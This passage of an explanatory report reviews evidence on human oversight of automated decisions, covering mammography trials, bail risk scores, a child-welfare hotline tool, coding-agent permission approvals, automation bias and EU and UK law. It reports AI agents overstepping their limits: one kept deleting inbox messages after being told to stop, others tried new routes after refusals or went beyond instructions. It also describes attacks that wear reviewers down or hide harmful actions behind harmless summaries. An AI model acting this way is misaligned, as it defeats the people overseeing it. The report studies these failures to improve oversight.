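| Whether to recall the woman for more tests | Radiologists | Radiologists, with instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the alarm is obviously false |

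The trial therefore let the AI decide only whether a second radiologist would look at the scan. About 92% of the women did not get a second reading. A radiologist still read every scan and could recall a woman whatever her score.

The table below combines early results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

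| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The last row, cancers that appear between screenings, was the trial's main test because these include cancers that radiologists missed. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new arrangement if it led to at most 20% more of these cancers. It led to 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that removing most second readings was acceptably safe, but not that AI support reduces cancers between screenings.

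AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found at the next visit, and some may never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and AI-supported screening did not find more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. This pattern is encouraging, but the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

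The results do not support letting this software decide whom to recall. Radiologists recalled 39% of the 655 women whose scans the software ranked as extra high risk, despite instructions to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls, compared with the 1,110 women whom radiologists recalled.

It is also unclear which part of the arrangement helped. Radiologists could see the risk score as well as the marks, and the researchers hoped this would make them more alert on high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms on the others. A hospital that dropped the second reading without showing the remaining radiologist the score and marks might get worse results.

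The software has since changed too. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would roughly halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist sees. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

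### The German screening study

The PRAIM study was larger but did not assign women at random. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The 119 radiologists could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support for each scan. Two radiologists read every scan, with or without AI support, so the AI never made a decision alone.

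The AI advised radiologists in two ways. It tagged the least suspicious scans, 59% of those in the AI group, as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. These figures include a large statistical adjustment. The raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists could see the AI's tags before choosing a viewer, and some read the scans tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This put more of the likely cancers in the comparison group. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it. Several checks supported the correction, but it accounts for more than half of the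 measured increase in detection, so the evidence is weaker than MASAI's.

The alerts are easier to assess. They appeared on 2,233 scans that a radiologist had judged clear. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed. It will take two or three years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

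### Could AI clear normal scans alone?

Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group read 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged as normal, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. If the AI had cleared those scans on its own, radiologists would have had less than half as much reading to do. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, instead of 17.6% higher, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower, instead of 2.5% lower.

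Saving radiologists' time is a strong argument for automation. Reading a scan tagged as normal took 39 seconds on average, so reading all of them once takes about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. Radiologists could spend that time on women who are more likely to be ill.

But automation might miss more than 20 cancers. Radiologists in the comparison group found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI rated normal. At that rate, radiologists would have found 36 in the AI group, not 20. The difference could be due to chance or to differences between the women in the two groups, but the "normal" tag may also have made radiologists look less carefully. The calculation also leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

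A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD replaced only one of the two radiologists with AI. Eisemann and colleagues report that this arrangement found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The AI could send a scan to a meeting of radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman.

In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues reported an early medical test of learned deferral in *Nature Medicine*. Their system, CoDoC, learns from past cases in which score ranges the AI is more reliable than clinicians. It accepts the AI's answer in those ranges and defers to clinicians on the rest.

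On past scans from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than two radiologists with an arbitrator, missed no more cancers and cut clinicians' work by 66%. But the radiologists had read those scans as part of their ordinary work, so the test could not measure how well they would read if the AI had already removed the easy scans and a much larger share of the remaining women had cancer.

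### Risk scores for bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go free before trial and on what conditions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Simulations suggested that following an algorithm could have cut misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct.

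Real courts have not seen gains on this scale. Judges still make the final decision and often overrule the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing shrank over time.

The best test of whether scores help judges is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, by a team including the statistician Kosuke Imai. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. In a random half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a person's risk from age and criminal history. It came with a recommendation to release the person on a signed promise or require cash bail.

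Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding cash from someone who would have done neither without it. Because of the selective labels problem, researchers can't count mistakes of the second kind directly, but random assignment lets them measure the change in their number.

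Suppose 700 of every 1,000 people arrested would behave if released on a signature. If the judge releases 560 of them without the scores and 570 with the scores, needless demands for cash fall from 140 to 130. If the true number were 750, they would fall from 190 to 180, which is also a drop of 10. The researchers therefore do not need to know the true number, only that it is about the same in cases with the scores and cases without them.

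In the real trial, showing the judge the scores did not significantly change how often either kind of mistake occurred, because it did not change many decisions. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge had seen it and 69.9% when the judge had not. The analysis used interim data, so the final figures could differ somewhat.

No group in the trial had its bail set by the recommendation alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits on how well that would have worked. Following the recommendation alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white people. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with the outcome bail is meant to prevent. When that outcome was a missed court date, the judge's decisions were clearly better only if needless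 cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They jailed about 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended jailing.

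A judge may overrule an algorithm because she is more lenient or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released more people than others. The researchers used outcomes from the more lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. Without that step, they could only have said that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

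With it, they estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six people, did better. On average, overruling raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule.

These six or so were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. The difference was in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

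| | Judges who did better than the algorithm | Judges who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Details in the case report | Gave more weight to warning signs such as a threat to a victim | Gave too much weight to weak signs such as an out-of-state address |
| Conditions of release | More often required treatment or counselling | More often required cash |
| After another defendant committed a violent crime while on release | Reacted less | Jailed more low-risk people |
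| What they said mattered when setting bail | Mental health, drug use and financial resources | Demographic factors such as race |

A court could use these findings to train judges, or to limit overruling of the algorithm by those who do it badly. But the profile is based on only six judges, and the explanations are less certain than the overall result. The study also assumes that judges should consider only the risk of misconduct, as the city's law requires, but some judges may have had other aims.

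The Wisconsin judge did better than the recommendation, while most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the algorithm, but the two bail studies measured different things. The Wisconsin recommendation called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge, without seeing it, required cash in 25%. The recommendation led to more mistakes partly because it was stricter. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness and tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked people by risk. An algorithm can rank people well and still make bad recommendations if officials set the cut-off in the wrong place.

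A recommendation can also affect decisions separately from the score. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This may be because a judge who follows a recommendation can expect less blame if the defendant then commits a crime. A court that wants judges to use a score only as information should think carefully before attaching a recommendation to it.

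### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. Hotline workers decided whether to send someone to investigate. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the tool flagged the call for a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

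For more than a year, a technical fault fed wrong information into some of the scores, often recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. The fault offered a rare chance to study how people respond to an algorithm's errors, because no ethics board would allow researchers to show workers false scores about real children.

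The workers did pay attention to the tool. Calls that met the standard for a mandatory investigation were investigated 58% of the time before the tool was introduced and 71% of the time afterwards, although the share of all calls investigated stayed at about 45%.

The workers did not follow the tool blindly, though. They investigated 66% of the calls it flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at catching errors when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. When they investigated calls with understated scores, the agency offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range.

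This is good evidence that people can limit the damage from a faulty algorithm, but it doesn't show that they noticed the fault. A worker who heard an alarming call and looked up the family's history might have decided to investigate regardless of the score. Workers also investigated wrongly flagged calls more often than the average call, which makes the evidence on wrong flags less reassuring. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, but the flag may have prompted other investigations.

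De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workers did so well. They could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers who have always had a score might do worse, and so might workers who see only a summary of the records, if the fault that corrupted the score also corrupted the summary.

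### Why a screening result does not carry over to bail

| | Breast screening | Bail | Child welfare hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm predicts | Whether a woman has cancer now | Whether a person will miss court or commit a crime | Whether a child will be removed from home or referred again |
| What it settled without a person | In MASAI, whether a second radiologist read the scan | Nothing | Whether a supervisor had to approve a decision not to investigate |
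| What people knew that it did not | Symptoms the woman reported | Details of the charge, health and housing | What the caller said |
| What the studies could not observe | Whether each extra cancer would have caused harm | How each jailed person would have behaved if released | Whether children were safe when nobody investigated |

In MASAI, the software sorted the scans into separate lists, so a radiologist could not restore the second reading by ignoring the score. Judges in the Dane County trial could disregard the advice and often did, so that trial is evidence about giving judges advice. It provides little evidence about what would happen if a score determined how the court handled a case.

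Cancer is also easier to predict than behaviour. The newer version of MASAI's software has an AUROC of 0.93 for distinguishing women with cancer from those without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which the AUROCs of bail risk scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Relying on such scores would produce many more mistakes, even if judges followed them perfectly.

The mistakes have different consequences too. If MASAI's software wrongly gives a scan a low score, one radiologist still reads it, and most women are screened again within two years. If a missed cancer causes symptoms before then, a cancer registry records it, so researchers can count such errors in both groups. A person wrongly kept in jail loses their freedom at once, and no later record reveals the mistake.

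A closer equivalent to MASAI would be a court that used scores to decide which defendants get a longer hearing or a second judge. None of the bail studies tested this. There would be room for more scrutiny in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where hearings generally lasted less than five minutes and judges usually made up their minds beforehand. More scrutiny would help only if judges used the extra information well, and most judges in that city did not.

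## Does a person who must approve each decision remain a real check?

Organisations often respond to worries about an AI system by requiring a person to approve each of its decisions. Utah's prescription pilot began this way, and the judges and hotline workers in the previous section also had the final say. But approval is a real check only if the person would stop a bad decision. To do that, the person needs enough time to examine the decision, information about its effects, the competence to judge it, the authority to overrule the AI and a realistic chance of noticing that something is wrong.

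The hotline workers in Allegheny County had several of these advantages, including access to the original records and experience from before the tool existed. People who supervise coding agents often have less information. These agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission before each risky step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, approving a request to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, even though the request looks routine.

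A person who can refuse an agent's requests may also have less control than it seems. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The practitioner could not tell whether it still stayed within the intended limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

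Even a well-informed user has to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step an agent takes is accurate and safe, and agents produce material faster than anyone can read it (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests, even though such tests often miss errors.

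### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful, and a reviewer catches 30% of the harmful ones. She stops six and approves 14. If she also refuses 1% of the harmless actions, that adds about 100 refusals, so only about one refusal in 18 prevents harm.

If she handles 100 requests a day, she sees a harmful action about every five working days and stops one about every 17. At ten seconds per request, each harmful action she stops takes 4.6 hours of reviewing. If she spent two minutes on each request and that raised her catch rate to 90%, she would stop 18 harmful actions rather than six, but reviewing would take 333 hours rather than 28. Hurrying may therefore be a reasonable response to the workload, much as it was for the recruiters who made less effort with a better AI.

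Asking the reviewer to approve fewer actions can help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second reviewer is tired enough to approve a malicious action. These results come from modelling, not an experiment with people, but the example above illustrates the argument. Suppose a filter selects 200 of the 10,000 actions for review, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. If the reviewer spends two minutes on each and catches three quarters of the harmful ones, she stops 12 in less than seven hours. She stops twice as many as before in about a quarter of the time, but nobody reviews the four harmful actions that the filter missed.

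This is another case of deferral, and it depends on how well the filter predicts which actions are harmful. The coding-tool company Cursor reports that its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. After a block, the agent can often find a safer alternative, so it interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

The discussion so far assumes that harmful actions turn up by chance, but an attacker could wear a reviewer down on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without examining them. An attacker might also show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

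### What users of coding agents do

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97%.

These figures alone can't prove rubber-stamping, though they are often taken as proof, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests in the example above. A comparison within the same product is more suggestive. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, and they are also better placed to judge them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Users may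 also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they spotted a danger.

Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked two habits.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
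| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

One explanation is that people get tired of approval requests and stop looking at them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Anthropic favours another explanation, that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. The rise in interruptions supports this, because someone who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt.

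But interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action. Users interrupted most often to supply technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input anyway, and that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action. The figures are also averages, so they could combine some users who watch closely with others who have stopped watching. Watching also works only if the user can step in before the damage is done, so it is better suited to writing code that a developer can test and reverse than to deleting a database or making a payment.

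The same two explanations are possible in code review, where a person checks a proposed change before it joins a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over a similar period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

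Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. But better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure the code's quality directly. A reviewer who approves 37% of changes is also far from approving everything, and a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), describes the shift in behaviour as small.

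### Tests with planted errors

To tell justified trust from inattention, researchers need cases where they know the AI is wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

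The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They also added little to the automated check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, so requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is the best direct evidence that approving every action can fail as a check, but it has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who reached their fiftieth request before the dangerous one appeared may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. The automated check makes mistakes too. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly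 classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Yan's experiment suggests that tiredness is only part of the problem. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

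| Who decides what needs approval | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the user approves every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| An AI model | 10.0 | 46% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 60% |

People in the second group saw only ten requests, seven of which they arguably should have refused, yet they did no better than people who saw all 18. Those who wrote their own rules did worst. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they could tell the assistant to act without asking, ask first or never act. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about.

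Some of these approvals may have been sensible. When people had to approve every action, 88% accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% accepted a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as errors because the user had requested neither. People in all three groups also said they had a high degree of control, so an organisation cannot find out whether its reviewers are an effective check by asking them.

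### Automation bias

People can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to use an automated system's output instead of looking for information oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed the same events 3% of the time, although both groups could read the same accurate gauges. Students with the aid also followed some of its instructions that the gauges showed to be wrong.

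Specialists make similar mistakes to students, though students might be unusually easy to mislead. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
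|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study does not show how many of these mistakes they would have made unaided. No patient's health depended on the answers, either. When a qualified person agrees with an AI after seeing its answer, that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

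### Loss of skill

A reviewer who is competent when an AI system is introduced may not remain competent. Bainbridge made this argument about process plants, and the best-known recent evidence from medicine is a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. After four Polish centres introduced AI to point out polyps during colonoscopies, doctors used it in some colonoscopies but not in others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

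Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

Something other than lost skill might explain the drop in detection. The study did not assign patients or periods at random, and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier doctors may have examined patients less thoroughly. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, less than before it arrived, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight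 something, and that habit could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Some skills fade more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots' manual control was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. A supervisor needs these skills most, since taking over is useful only once somebody has noticed that the automation is wrong. The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand.

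Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying work. They also want developers to build in pauses at important points. These measures are sensible responses to the evidence, but they use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others stress that officials may overrule it, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Because people generally cannot do what these policies expect, he also argues, the policies legitimise flawed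 systems. When critics object that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, an agency can point to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official may take the blame for a choice that senior staff and the software's supplier largely determined.

Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, he would require it to show that using one is appropriate at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

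People sometimes do limit the damage from a faulty algorithm, as the Allegheny hotline workers did. Their example shows that oversight can work, and it fits Green's proposal well. The county could have cited such a result as evidence for keeping its workers in charge, but an agency whose staff had never seen the original records could not.

Others defend oversight because a person can hear an objection, explain a refusal and answer for it. This matters to someone who has lost a benefit, even if the decision was correct. But it is a stronger reason to have someone available to hear appeals than to have an official approve thousands of decisions that nobody disputes.

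A more practical objection is that Green's reviews could themselves become a formality, with agencies commissioning favourable studies and few members of the public reading them. That could happen, but his proposal still has an advantage over requiring a signature, because it calls for data on how many of the system's errors an agency's staff would catch. Anthropic similarly warns that requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells an agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence from planted errors supports it.

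### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article was due to apply to uses such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the article applies from 2 August 2028.

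Under the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each would independently catch 30% of false matches, together they would catch 51%, or fewer if they tend to miss the same ones.

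These duties cover most of what an effective check needs, but they mainly concern what overseers are able to do. A provider must document its assessment of the oversight measures its system requires. It could support that assessment by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch, but the Act does not require such a test or set a minimum catch rate. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still have it.

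Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a decision rests on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

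In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

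The test in the ruling is what actually determines the outcome, not who signs the decision, and records of past decisions can show that. But the test only establishes whether the person has influence, not whether that influence improves decisions. The mid-Atlantic bail judges plainly had influence, yet most of them did worse than the algorithm they overruled. A lender could likewise reduce its reliance on a score by having staff overrule it at random, which would make its decisions worse.

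British law now uses a different test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act itself does not require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors.

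The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, came closer to asking for evidence in guidance it wrote under the previous law. If reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. That puts some burden on the organisation to prove that reviewers considered the case, but not that they would have spotted a mistake. Agreement rates cannot show whether reviewers would spot mistakes, because even a perfect reviewer of a system that errs once in 500 decisions would agree with it 499 times.

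## How can authority be handed over in stages and taken back?

An organisation can widen an AI system's authority one step at a time as evidence builds up that it works well, and narrow it again if later evidence is bad. The table shows how a clinic might do this for prescription renewals, using invented pass marks.

| Stage | What happens | Test for entering | When to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
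| 1. Silent | The AI records an answer, which the physician does not see | Good results on past requests | – |
| 2. Advice | The physician sees the AI's answer and then decides | Over 500 silent cases, the AI makes no more unsafe choices than the physicians | Physicians make more errors with the advice than without it |
| 3. Full review | The AI sends the renewal, and a physician checks every one within a day | No unsafe recommendation in 250 cases | One unsafe renewal |
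| 4. Sampled review | The AI sends the renewal, and a physician checks 10% of them | No unsafe renewal in 1,000 cases | Four or more errors in a month's random sample of 200 |

The silent stage is the only one in which physicians decide without any influence from the AI. When a physician and the AI disagree, a second physician who doesn't know which answer came from the AI can judge which was right. The second physician should also check some cases where they agree, since both can be wrong. The clinic then has error rates for the physicians and the AI, which it needs to decide whether to delegate at all.

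The advice stage is less informative, and advice can make decisions worse, as it did for many radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. A clinic that plans to delegate could reasonably keep this stage short. Full review should be temporary too, because reviewers tire of approving routine cases.

Before the clinic hands authority to the software, it should decide what would justify taking that authority back. Once the software has saved months of work, staff will be tempted to treat each error as an exception.

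### What a clean record proves

If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 250 cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2%, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 such cases. Any errors in those cases raise the bound.

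| Cases reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

Requiring a trial with no errors is a crude way to tell good software from bad. Software that errs on 1% of cases has an 8% chance of passing a 250-case trial, while software that errs on 0.1% has a 22% chance of failing it. In a 3,000-case trial, the better software would fail 95% of the time. A long trial should therefore allow a few errors, unless they are very serious.

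The bounds also assume that the reviewer notices every error. If she notices half, 250 clean reviews give a bound of 2.4%. If she notices only 14%, the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the bound is almost 9%.

Even 3,000 clean cases provide little evidence about rare disasters. A service with that record that handles 100,000 renewals a year could still cause about 100 serious errors annually. The bound also applies only to cases like the ones reviewed. If the clinic adds a drug, starts seeing a different kind of patient or installs a new version of the software, it should restart the count for the affected cases. A clinic's physicians are unlikely to all get worse on the same day, but a bad update can introduce the same error into thousands of decisions overnight.

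### Which cases to review

Suppose the software handles 2,000 renewals a month, and a physician has time to review 200. Two hundred of the renewals are for patients who have kidney disease or take many other drugs. The software gets 4% of these wrong and 0.5% of the other 1,800, so it makes 17 errors in all.

A random sample of 200 would find fewer than two of the errors on average. Reviewing all the high-risk renewals would find eight, but nobody would know if the software got worse on the other 1,800. A compromise is to review 100 chosen at random from each group, which finds 4.5 errors on average. To estimate the total, the clinic counts each error in the high-risk group twice, because it reviewed half of that group, and each error in the other group 18 times. On average this gives 4 × 2 + 0.5 × 18 = 17, which is the true total. But because each error found in the larger group counts 18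 times, the estimate will vary widely from month to month.

A larger sample also lets the clinic notice a decline sooner. Suppose the overall error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, and the clinic uses the trigger in the first table, four errors in a random sample of 200. Each month, it then has a 57% chance of going back to full review, compared with 2% if the error rate had not changed. On average, the clinic takes nearly two months to notice the rise, and by then the software has made about 70 errors. With a sample of 100 and a trigger of three errors, the clinic takes about three months.

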